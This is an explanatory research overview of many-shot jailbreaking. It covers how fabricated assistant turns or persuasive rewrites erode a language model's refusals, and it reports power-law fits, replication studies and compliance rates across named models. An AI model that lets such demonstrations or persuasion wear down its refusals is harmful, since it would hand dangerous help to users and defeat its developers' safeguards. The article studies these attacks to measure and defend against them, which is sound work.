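# Why examples in a prompt can override a language model's safety training more reliably than arguments

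## What demonstrations, arguments and safety training are

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. One way to override this training is to fill the model's input, its prompt, with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. After enough examples, some models answer a request they would otherwise refuse. Researchers call this technique many-shot jailbreaking when it uses dozens to hundreds of examples. Reasoned arguments for the same answer have often been less effective, although persuasion also works on some models, and several models from 2026 resist plain examples.

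### Text prediction and the chat format

Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, gives the standard account of how a model writes. Software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model takes the sequence so far and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. After "The capital of France is", the token for "Paris" gets a high probability and most others get almost none. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, so a prompt can change the output only by changing the text the model predicts from.

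A conversation with a chatbot is also one long text to the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with a role. User messages contain what a person typed, and assistant messages contain the model's replies. Other roles are for the company, the application's developer and tool output. The application attaches the role labels, and the model receives the whole list as tokens.

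This arrangement makes it easy for a prompt to contain assistant turns that the model never wrote. By default, Anthropic's API keeps no memory between requests, according to its developer documentation, *Using the Messages API*. The developer's program therefore sends the full history each time, and the developer may write the earlier assistant messages by hand. OpenAI also allows this. Developers may do it for innocent reasons, such as showing the model a preferred format. Ordinary chat apps are more restrictive. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) noted that ChatGPT and Claude.ai gave users no way to insert an invented dialogue history. Developers could once also write the first words of Claude's reply and have the model continue from there. Models newer than the Claude 4.5 generation reject such requests, but they still accept invented turns earlier in the conversation.

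The 2025 *Model Spec* gives assistant messages no authority, so a model should not treat a sentence in an earlier assistant turn as an order. (OpenAI has since reorganised the document in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026.) An example can still affect the model without authority because it changes the text from which the model predicts the next token, and it contains no order that the model could rank and set aside.

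### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from its prompt, with no change to its weights. The term became common with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3. They tested the model with three kinds of prompt. Zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction in ordinary language, one-shot prompts added one worked example, and few-shot prompts included as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. A "shot" is one example, or demonstration. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several, so most of the gain came from the first example.

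Naming capitals is a standard harmless example. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd and colleagues, 2023) uses it as one of more than 40 simple test tasks, and *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of it. One prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago and France with Paris, then gives Egypt followed by a blank. The other tells the model to map a country to its capital, then gives Egypt. The right answer to both is Cairo, but the first prompt doesn't state the task, so the model has to infer it from the pattern.

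The word "learning" may overstate what happens here. A model that completes the list correctly could have worked out a new rule from three pairs, or it could have recognised a task it had seen many times in training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, points out that the GPT-3 paper deliberately left this open and used the term for both. Most tasks in this literature are familiar, so recognition is often the more natural explanation.

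Davidson and colleagues also argue that learning from examples is the more basic of the two abilities, because it appears in models straight after their first stage of training, while following instructions requires further training. "Requires" seems a little strong, since GPT-3 had no such further training and still scored 81.5 on CoQA without any examples, but there is a real difference in degree. This difference is relevant to refusal, which also comes from the later stages of training. A model can continue a pattern before it has been trained to obey or refuse, though this order does not by itself show which tendency prevails when they conflict.

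### Requests, instructions, arguments and demonstrations

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer in rhyme, and the question is what causes the tides.

A bare request contains only the question, such as one about the tides, and the model will almost certainly answer in prose because nothing in the prompt suggests another form. An instruction adds a sentence telling the model to answer in rhyme. An argument gives the model a reason to rhyme, for example that the answer is for a class of six-year-olds and that children of that age remember verses better than paragraphs. Demonstrations are other questions with rhyming answers, such as one about rainbows and one about volcanoes, placed before the question about the tides, and they need not include the word "rhyme".

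Arguments are one form of persuasion, along with emotional appeals and false claims of authority. Someone who tells the model that the head of the school insists on verse is trying to persuade it, but gives no reason why verse would be better. In practice, an argument nearly always supports a request, and developers often put an instruction above their demonstrations. A fair comparison therefore has to keep the final request the same and change only the text around it.

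In the rhyme case, a plain instruction is enough because developers don't train models to avoid verse. With a harmful request, the prompt has to work against the model's training to refuse.

### How training produces refusals

Developers usually train a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The resulting base model continues text well but rarely refuses requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, tested models from several families at successive stages and found that the base versions almost never refused, while the instruction-trained versions refused reliably.

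Post-training is the stage after pretraining. *WildTrace* (2026) lists three usual methods for it: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches refusal.

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model requests paired with good replies. For a request x and a reply y, training lowers the loss

−log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the reply given the request. Lowering the loss makes the reply more probable. To teach refusal, developers pair harmful requests with refusals. The fine-tuning data in *How I Aligned Your Model* contained 91,642 examples of that sort, which made up 4.2% of the training signal, along with 25,103 short harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. A model that saw only the refusals might learn to turn down anything that looked faintly like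 them.

Supervised fine-tuning already teaches a model much of its refusal behavior. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared copies of OLMo, an openly documented model, that its developers released from each stage of training. Given 60 harmful requests, the base model rarely refused, while the copy released after supervised fine-tuning and every later copy refused nearly all of them.

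Preference optimisation adds a comparison. The training data now hold two replies to each request, one of which the developer prefers. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the loss for each pair is

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ).

y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ is the rejected one, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison with the frozen copy counts. The model and its copy start out identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training makes a refusal ten times as probable as it is under the frozen copy, and the harmful answer a tenth as probable, the loss falls to about 0.49 with β at 0.1. The model learns both to refuse and to move away from a particular harmful answer, which was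 not in the supervised fine-tuning data.

Developers build such pairs in different ways. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a company describes trying refusals written by people for its small model, then settling on refusals the model itself produced under a special system message. The company reports that the contrast between the paired answers teaches the model which categories of request to refuse. Pairs can be scarce. The harmful requests in *How I Aligned Your Model* yielded only 1,758 pairs, because the fine-tuned model never complied with most of the requests and so supplied no harmful answer to reject.

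*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) gives some reason to think that preference optimisation changes a model more when the preferred and rejected replies differ clearly. The study tracked the opinions that models express on topics such as immigration. Supervised fine-tuning mostly set these opinions, and preference optimisation rarely moved them, because the preferred and rejected replies in common datasets expressed such similar values. When the researchers built pairs with a clear difference in values, preference optimisation did shift the models' opinions. The study didn't test refusal, but the result may apply there too, since a refusal and a harmful answer differ about as clearly as two replies can.

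In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, each reply receives a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. In the version that uses human feedback, the scores come from a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer, and a penalty keeps the main model from drifting too far from where it started. If the scores favour refusing harmful requests, the model refuses them more often. Other versions score only whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, so they don't directly train the model to refuse.

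A model can refuse harmful requests that arrive alone but comply when examples come first. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) tested OLMo-3.1-32B after each stage of training, using prompts that included demonstrations of an assistant answering harmless requests. After supervised fine-tuning, the model complied with more harmful requests as the number of harmless demonstrations grew. This effect was no longer detectable after direct preference optimization (DPO), and the final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little. The results suggest that fine-tuning had left the model treating general helpfulness in the prompt as a cue to comply with any request, and that DPO removed that tendency. They come from one model family, though, and DPO on other developers' data may not have the same effect.

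Post-training can also use much less computation than pretraining. According to figures Türkoğlu collects, the largest version of InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, took 4.9 units of computation for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning. Pretraining GPT-3, the model it was built on, had taken 3,640. The proportions in current models may be quite different.

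### Two ways to measure compliance

The simplest measure is the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse. Researchers send the requests and have a classifier, often another language model, sort refusals from other replies. This measure can count a useless or garbled answer as compliance. It also misses changes in very low rates, since a model that complies once in a million attempts and one that complies once in ten thousand will both score zero on any test of practical size.

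Anil and colleagues therefore also used the negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply. They take a harmful answer a\* to a request q\*, put n demonstrations in front of the request, and compute

loss = −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*),

averaged over many requests and many draws of demonstrations. This is the same kind of quantity that supervised fine-tuning lowers, except that the reply is now one that the developers hope the model will not give. A lower loss means a more probable harmful reply. With natural logarithms, a loss L corresponds to a probability of e^(−L): a loss of 2 is a probability of about 0.14, and a loss of 5 is about 0.007. The step from one in a million to one in ten thousand, invisible in the compliance rate, shows up as a fall from 13.8 to 9.2.

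Converting a loss into a chance of compliance needs care when the reply is long. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the losses of the tokens add up. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a loss of about 10 and a probability of roughly 1 in 30,000, even though each token is likely. The loss also covers only one of the countless ways to phrase a harmful answer. For yes-or-no questions, which Anil and colleagues used in some of their tests, the loss comes close to giving the chance of compliance. For free text, it is more useful for measuring change from one prompt to another. Calculating the loss also requires access to the model's probabilities. Anil and colleagues lacked that access for Google's models, so they had to leave them out of this comparison.

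### Inside the model

Both measures ignore what happens inside the model, but some of the explanations for the power of examples depend on it. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a number of attention heads. A head scores how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one and brings in information from those with high scores. In a sentence about a river, this can give the word "bank" the right meaning. Each head computes its own scores, so different heads can track different relationships in the same text. The numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt are its activations. Unlike the weights, they change with every prompt, and any effect of a demonstration or an argument has to pass through them. Researchers can record the activations of a single head, replace them with values from a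 different prompt and see whether the answer changes. Davidson and colleagues used this method to find the heads that matter for tasks like naming capitals. They then combined the heads' average outputs into a function vector, which can make a model perform the task when added to its activations.

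## How refusals weaken as examples are added

During 2023, the longest prompt a language model could take grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, enough for several novels. Other researchers had already reported that year that a few examples of compliance could weaken a model's refusals. Anil and colleagues used the longer prompts to test the effect of hundreds of examples. Most later work on the question starts from their results, published in 2024.

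### The 2024 experiments

Anil and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023. Each prompt contained demonstrations in random order, followed by a new request, and the researchers recorded how the model answered it.

One test used harmful requests in four categories. A classifier built on Claude 2.0 sorted the answers into refusals and harmful replies, and agreed with human labels about 98% of the time. Another test asked yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, such as psychopathy, where the harmful answer is the one a person with that trait would give. The last test asked harmless questions, such as one about buying a guitar, and its demonstrations showed an assistant insulting the person who asked.

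The table gives the percentage of harmful replies from Claude 2.0 to the harmful requests.

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

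The rates of harmful responses barely changed with up to 8 examples, then climbed and were still rising at 205 examples, when the prompt was nearly 70,000 tokens long. Anil and colleagues report that the attack had no effect with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256, and they report no plateau.

With 205 examples, Claude 2.0 still gave no harmful reply to six in ten of the violent or hateful requests. Its rate of harmful replies to discriminatory requests had risen only three percentage points since 128 examples, which could be noise or the start of a plateau. The model needed far fewer examples to start insulting users, perhaps because a harmless question gives it nothing to refuse. It insulted them more than half the time after about 8 examples and more than 90% of the time after 256.

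The researchers compared models on the questions about psychopathy. Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time once the prompt held around 128 examples. This comparison did not include the harmful requests, so the table above applies only to Claude 2.0. A separate group within the team used its own code to repeat the experiment on Claude 2.0 with HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and got consistent results.

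### The power law

With fewer than 8 examples, nearly all the compliance rates are close to zero, so Anil and colleagues turned to the loss on a harmful reply, which still changes in that range. It is also cheap to measure, because a single pass through a long prompt yields the loss after one example, after two, and so on to the end. They found that the losses fit the formula

−E[log P] = C · n^(−α) + K.

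P is the probability of a particular harmful reply, E is an average, and n is the number of examples. C sets the height of the curve and equals the loss after one example when K is zero. α sets how fast the loss falls as examples are added, and K is the level it approaches as their number grows.

When K is zero, taking logs of both sides gives log(loss) = log C − α log n. This is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. Its intercept is log C and its slope is −α, though researchers usually call α the slope.

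An invented example shows how the formula behaves. Let C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0.

| Examples (n) | Loss | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the loss. The loss declines smoothly, but the probability seems to cross a threshold. Going from 1 example to 4 makes the reply more than fifty times as likely, and a test with twenty requests would probably miss the change. Between 4 and 64 examples the probability rises from 2% to 37%, which any test would catch. The same thing may have happened with Claude 2.0, where the first 8 examples seemed to do nothing. (Strictly, e^(−loss) gives a geometric mean of the probabilities, which is never higher than their ordinary average.)

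All three constants matter for defence. If K were 1, the probability in this example could not exceed e^(−1), or about 0.37, however long the prompt. If K is zero, reducing the loss to 0.5 takes (C / 0.5)^(1/α) examples, or 256 here. Doubling C to 16 raises that number to 1,024, which still fits in a long prompt. Halving α to 0.25 instead raises it to 65,536, so the debate over training against the attack is largely about whether training can change the slope.

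In the real data, the law held on all three kinds of test, and the four categories of harmful request had similar slopes despite their different content. The fit was poorer at the left of the plot, since the losses settled onto a straight line only after enough examples. Anil and colleagues therefore also tried a "bounded" version,

loss = C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K,

where n_c is a further constant that makes the curve level off when n is small. It described an older family of models well, even with few examples. But it has one more constant to adjust, and the researchers acknowledge that this alone might account for the better fit.

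### The same curve on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues also measured the loss on six sets of questions unrelated to safety, including trivia, logic puzzles and common-sense reasoning, and it again fell as a power law as examples were added. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If it does, developers may find it hard to prevent the jailbreak without damaging in-context learning. The results aren't fully comparable, though, because the researchers tested the questions unrelated to safety on the base model from which Anthropic built Claude 2.0, which had no safety training.

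The pattern extends beyond language. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fits a power law to the errors of video models on harmless tasks, and in one condition the error fell by 5.9% each time the number of examples doubled. (In the invented example above, each doubling cuts the loss by 29%.) Finding the pattern in video models too makes the link to in-context learning more plausible, but it also makes the curve less informative, because many unrelated processes could produce a curve this common.

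Anil and colleagues themselves show how little it takes. In their toy model, one attention head collects a vector v_i from each example and averages them:

h_n = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n) / n.

The rest of the network turns this average into a probability of a harmful reply. As n grows, the average approaches a long-run value, and its typical distance from that value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Over many prompts, gaps in opposite directions cancel out, leaving an effect of the squared gap, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The expected probability therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of −1. This derivation requires only that the network take a mean, and does not depend on harm or refusal.

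Averaging over requests can also create a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studied repeated attempts at the same request, with no examples added. For each request, the negative log of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. When the researchers averaged the success rates over all requests before taking the negative log, the result fell as a power law, because the hardest requests account for most of the remaining failures once the easy ones have succeeded.

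Something similar could happen with examples. Suppose the loss on each request falls as e^(−rn), and the rate r varies across requests, following an exponential distribution with mean 1. The average loss is then exactly 1/(1 + n). On a log-log plot, this approaches a straight line for large n, although no single request follows a power law. None of the experiments shows that many-shot jailbreaking works this way, but an averaged curve can't rule it out.

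The power law may not be the best description. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fitted four formulas to results from seven models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The tests included reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests from HarmBench. The typical error, as a fraction of the average value, was 0.168 for the power law, 0.164 for the bounded version, 0.163 for a formula derived from Bayes' theorem and 0.160 for a logistic curve. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula assumes that the model treats examples as evidence about its task, while the power law assumes nothing about the cause. Because the two fit almost equally well, evidence for a shared mechanism would have to come from elsewhere, such as the model's activations.

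### Larger models

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given loss. They also had a larger α, so their loss fell faster as examples were added. Anil and colleagues concluded that larger models might be even more susceptible to the attack.

Their own appendix complicates this. For the older family of models, which went up to 52 billion parameters, they tested questions that invite common misconceptions and school mathematics problems. There the best description was

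loss = C_n · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N · (1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N),

where N is the number of parameters and the other new symbols are constants. The number of examples and the size of the model contribute separate terms. A larger model has a lower loss throughout, but α_n is the same for every size, so it learns from examples no faster. The formula did not hold for the psychopathy questions. Whether size speeds up learning from examples therefore seems to depend on the task, and the harmless tasks in this appendix don't behave like the harmful ones.

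*Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) examined the Cerebras-GPT family, whose seven models range from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. It found that as the models grew, false statements in the prompt influenced their predictions less, while random tokens influenced them more. Neither kind of text shows a model complying with a request, so the results are only indirect evidence about refusals. Still, it would be risky to assume that everything in a prompt gains influence as models grow.

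### Later replications

Later studies mostly agree that examples can wear down refusals, but not all of them found the steady rise of 2024.

The closest evidence comes from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B personality questions like those Anil and colleagues had used. The probability of the harmful answer rose slowly at first, then quickly as it passed about 50%, and levelled off, all within 128 examples. They chose these questions partly because models learn them fast, so harder tasks might not show the whole curve.

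Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, placed between 1 and 16 harmful examples before the same harmful request and recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. After 1 example, the activations resembled those for harmful requests sent alone. They shifted further each time the number of examples doubled, and after 16 they resembled those for harmless requests.

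These prompts were short, and much longer ones can cause other problems. Arora and colleagues saw many models deteriorate near their maximum prompt length, so they discarded the last tenth of their data.

The results that differ most from the 2024 findings come from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. They sent 50 clearly harmful requests to Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. To separate the effect of the number of examples from that of prompt length, they filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. The attacks' success depended mainly on prompt length. Success rates were high for some short prompts, fell as the prompts grew and recovered near the maximum length. Examples of an assistant answering harmless questions worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models.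 Even meaningless filler text had an effect. If this were true in general, the number of examples, n, in the power law would only be a proxy for prompt length, and examples of compliance would have no special effect.

These experiments don't support so strong a conclusion. Most of the prompts opened with an instruction meant to undermine the model's refusals, so they tested the instruction and the examples together. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The harmful examples came from public datasets, which developers may already have used in safety training, whereas Anil and colleagues had generated new ones. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, harmful examples did work better than harmless ones.

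Sihui Dai and Mann Patel got a different result for the instruction-tuned version of that model. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, they gave four open-weight models between 4 and 128 demonstrations and varied the share that were harmful. With no examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 33.8% of harmful requests. With 64 examples, its compliance rate was 10.5 percentage points below that baseline when 16 were harmful and 17 points above it when 48 were. Both mixtures had the same number of examples, so length alone probably doesn't explain the difference. A control in which the harmless examples were close rewrites of the harmful requests showed the same trend.

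Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B also complied more as the share of harmful examples rose. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, started at 10.3% compliance and stayed low. The order of the examples also mattered, which a formula based only on their number can't capture. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Gemma-4-31B complied with 51.1% of requests when the harmful examples came last, and with 22% to 32% in the other orders. Its rate with no examples was 22.4%, so in some orders the harmful examples had almost no effect.

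Success rates are hard to compare across these studies because each used a different judge to decide what counted as success, so a trend within one study is more reliable than a difference between two. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one type of attack in two ways. Its success rate was 96.0% when they searched the answers for keywords and 2.7% when a language model graded them.

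There is little evidence on recent closed models. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that in a specially built task, the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 rose from 0% with no harmful examples to 94% with five. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports a 0% success rate on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol for prompts with 256 examples, but OpenAI's filters blocked those prompts before the model could answer, so the result doesn't show whether the model itself would have refused.

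## Demonstrations and arguments compared directly

Examples can weaken a model's refusals, but to find out whether arguments are less effective, researchers have to try both on the same requests and the same model, and very few have done so.

### Many-shot prompts and persuasion on HarmBench

The best evidence in favour of examples comes from the separate group that repeated the 2024 experiment on HarmBench. Anil and colleagues report the group's results in an appendix. The group sent 200 harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, to Claude 2.0, one of the most robust models on the benchmark. HarmBench had already reported success rates for several other attacks on the same model, so the group could compare its results with those.

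With 128 examples in the prompt, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 31% of the requests. The next most effective attack, PAIR, succeeded on 2%. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request in response to each refusal and submit it again.

The comparison also covered persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP), which restate a harmful request with techniques people use to persuade one another. PAP, hand-written attack prompts, and the plain requests all failed on every one of the 200 requests. Anil and colleagues left all three off their chart for that reason, so the chart alone doesn't show that persuasion was tested.

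The 31% and the 2% come from different judges. Anil and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide whether an answer was harmful, while HarmBench used its own classifier. The two agreed on 91% of 200,000 sample answers, and when they disagreed, HarmBench's classifier was usually the one that called the answer harmful. The older attacks were therefore scored more leniently, so the difference in judges probably doesn't explain the gap. The 31% may even be too low, because the group drew its examples from a pool in which some kinds of harm were rare, and the attack did worst on requests of those kinds. When the requests in the examples included wording from other attacks, the success rate rose to about 40%.

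The difference in length is harder to dismiss, because a prompt with 128 worked examples is far longer than a persuasive rewrite of a request, which usually takes a paragraph. The experiment also covers only one model, and models differ a great deal in how they respond to persuasion.

### An instruction against a run of examples

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) puts a harmless instruction and equally harmless examples that contradict it in a single prompt. The user first tells the model how to answer every question in the conversation, for instance by always saying "USA". Between 1 and 50 scripted turns follow, in which the assistant answers each question with "EU". The user then asks a new question, and the researchers record whether the model's answer matches the instruction or the pattern.

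The experiment covered 13 models and 13 instructions, with 420 trials for each pairing of model and instruction. Three of the models also received three more instructions. Five of the main instructions called for a fixed phrase, like "USA". The other eight called for answers that vary with the question, such as a translation into Russian when the scripted turns were in French, or code in JavaScript when they were in Python.

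The table gives the share of trials in which each model followed the instruction, averaged over all prompt lengths. It also gives the number of scripted turns at which that share first fell to half or less.

| Model | Fixed phrase: followed instruction | Fixed phrase: turns to reach half | Varied answer: followed instruction | Varied answer: turns to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
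| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
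| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

The paper's headline range of 1% to 99% applies only to the fixed phrases. With varied answers, the range is 4% to 70%, and the average over all models rises from 27% to 43%. A single contrary turn brought GPT-5.2 down to half on fixed phrases, but it lasted longer than any other model on varied answers.

General ability predicts little of this. Neither GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, nor IFBench, a test of following instructions, correlated significantly with the results on fixed phrases. On varied answers, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55, just short of the usual threshold for significance with 13 models. The models' own forecasts were also inaccurate in some cases. When Camassa and Shiller asked Llama 3.3 to predict its next answer on the fixed phrases, it predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time, but it followed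 it 93% of the time.

Camassa and Shiller then examined why varied answers held up better. Such answers depend on the question, and their wording changes from turn to turn, so either property could be responsible. To separate the two, they gave three models two more kinds of task. In one, the model had to label each question as science or humanities, so the answer depended on the question but was only one word. In the other, it had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a random animal or a random geography topic. The one-word labels averaged 43%, little better than the 39% for a fixed phrase. The random facts reached 69% for animals and 57% for geography, compared with 55% for the original varied tasks.

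These averages combine models that moved in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 went from 10% on a fixed phrase to 79% and 94% on random facts, and Gemma-3 27B went from 8% to about 40%, but Llama 3.3 fell from 99% to 51% and 73%. Both Llama models also did worse on varied answers in the main test, so varied wording doesn't protect every model.

The content of the instruction matters too. Models followed "I love being helpful" in 32% of trials and "I hate being helpful" in 18%, and they followed a true statement about the shape of the earth more often than a false one. Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for much of this difference. Across these fixed phrases, it followed 87% of instructions that agreed with its training and 6% of those that went against it. With varied answers, the average gap shrank to 4 points, and Kimi K2 had a large gap in the opposite direction.

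OLMo followed 4% of instructions after supervised fine-tuning alone. After DPO, it followed 11% of those calling for fixed phrases and 22% of those calling for varied answers. Reinforcement learning raised neither figure. In Dai and Patel's tests, harmless demonstrations also stopped raising OLMo's compliance with harmful requests at the DPO stage.

Letting a model reason before it answers helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tried. On varied answers, GPT-5.2's score rose from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4's from 4% to 60%. In one trial, though, Hermes-4 reasoned that it should answer "USA" and then wrote "EU".

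Telling the model in the user's message that the earlier answers were scripted could also weaken the examples' effect. Five of six models then followed the instruction more often, with Gemma-3 12B rising from 14% to 54%. But Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%, and the average gain of 8 points was not statistically significant.

Examples had the stronger effect in these experiments, but they were compared with instructions, which are weaker than arguments. The user gives no reason for wanting "USA", and the instruction is a single sentence at the start of the conversation, followed by up to 50 turns that conflict with it. The task is also harmless. Harmful answers are usually several sentences long and differ from one request to the next, so the results for varied answers are probably a better guide to jailbreaking. In those tests, examples overrode the instruction a little over half the time.

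A single contrary example can be enough to override an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to treat one word as if it were another, using 870 pairs of words. For example, if "letter" means "mouse", a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey should end with "letter". The instruction alone raised the average probability of such answers from 0% to 59%. Adding one ordinary sentence about a mouse reversed the model's preference, although such sentences had almost no effect without the instruction. The result comes from one model and a harmless task, but it suggests that the effect of an example depends on the instruction it accompanies.

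### Where persuasion succeeds

The main opposing evidence predates the many-shot experiments. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, introduced the persuasive prompts that later scored zero on HarmBench. They collected 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, marketing and other fields, and trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests with each one. Within ten trials, the rewritten prompts succeeded on at least 92% of 50 harmful requests to each of Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if a GPT-4 judge gave the answer the highest score for harm.

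Most of the 40 techniques are not arguments. Logical appeal and evidence-based persuasion plainly give the model reasons, and a few others, such as expert endorsement, arguably do too. But the list also includes compliments, favours, time pressure, threats, rumours and false promises. Since a success with any technique counted, the 92% doesn't measure how often reasoned arguments succeeded.

In an earlier test on GPT-3.5, Zeng and colleagues tried every technique in the collection on 42 requests in 14 categories of harm. Logical appeal was among the most effective, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats did relatively badly.

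The number of tries also needs care. One "trial" meant going through all 40 techniques, each in a new conversation, until one worked. Ten trials therefore allowed up to 400 prompts for each request. If every prompt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k prompts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each prompt has an independent 0.63% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 400 prompts succeeds is 92%. A study that sent one prompt per request would report a success rate below 1% for the same attack.

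Real attempts aren't independent, and the 60% rates show that some prompts did far better than this. Still, the formula gives a reason not to compare the 92% directly with the 31% from HarmBench. For ten fresh prompts with a 31% chance each, it gives a 98% chance that at least one would succeed, which is also unrealistic because some requests are much harder than others.

Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts never succeeded on Claude 1 or Claude 2 in three trials, or up to 120 prompts per request. None of the four other attacks they tried had a success rate above 4% on those models. In the HarmBench comparison, examples worked on a model that had resisted nearly everything else, which is evidence of their strength. But that model was also unusually hard to persuade, so the gap between examples and arguments might have been much smaller on GPT-4.

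Newer models are still susceptible to persuasion. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. They tested seven principles of persuasion, each against a control prompt of similar length and tone. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

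| Principle | Compliance with control prompt | Compliance with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |

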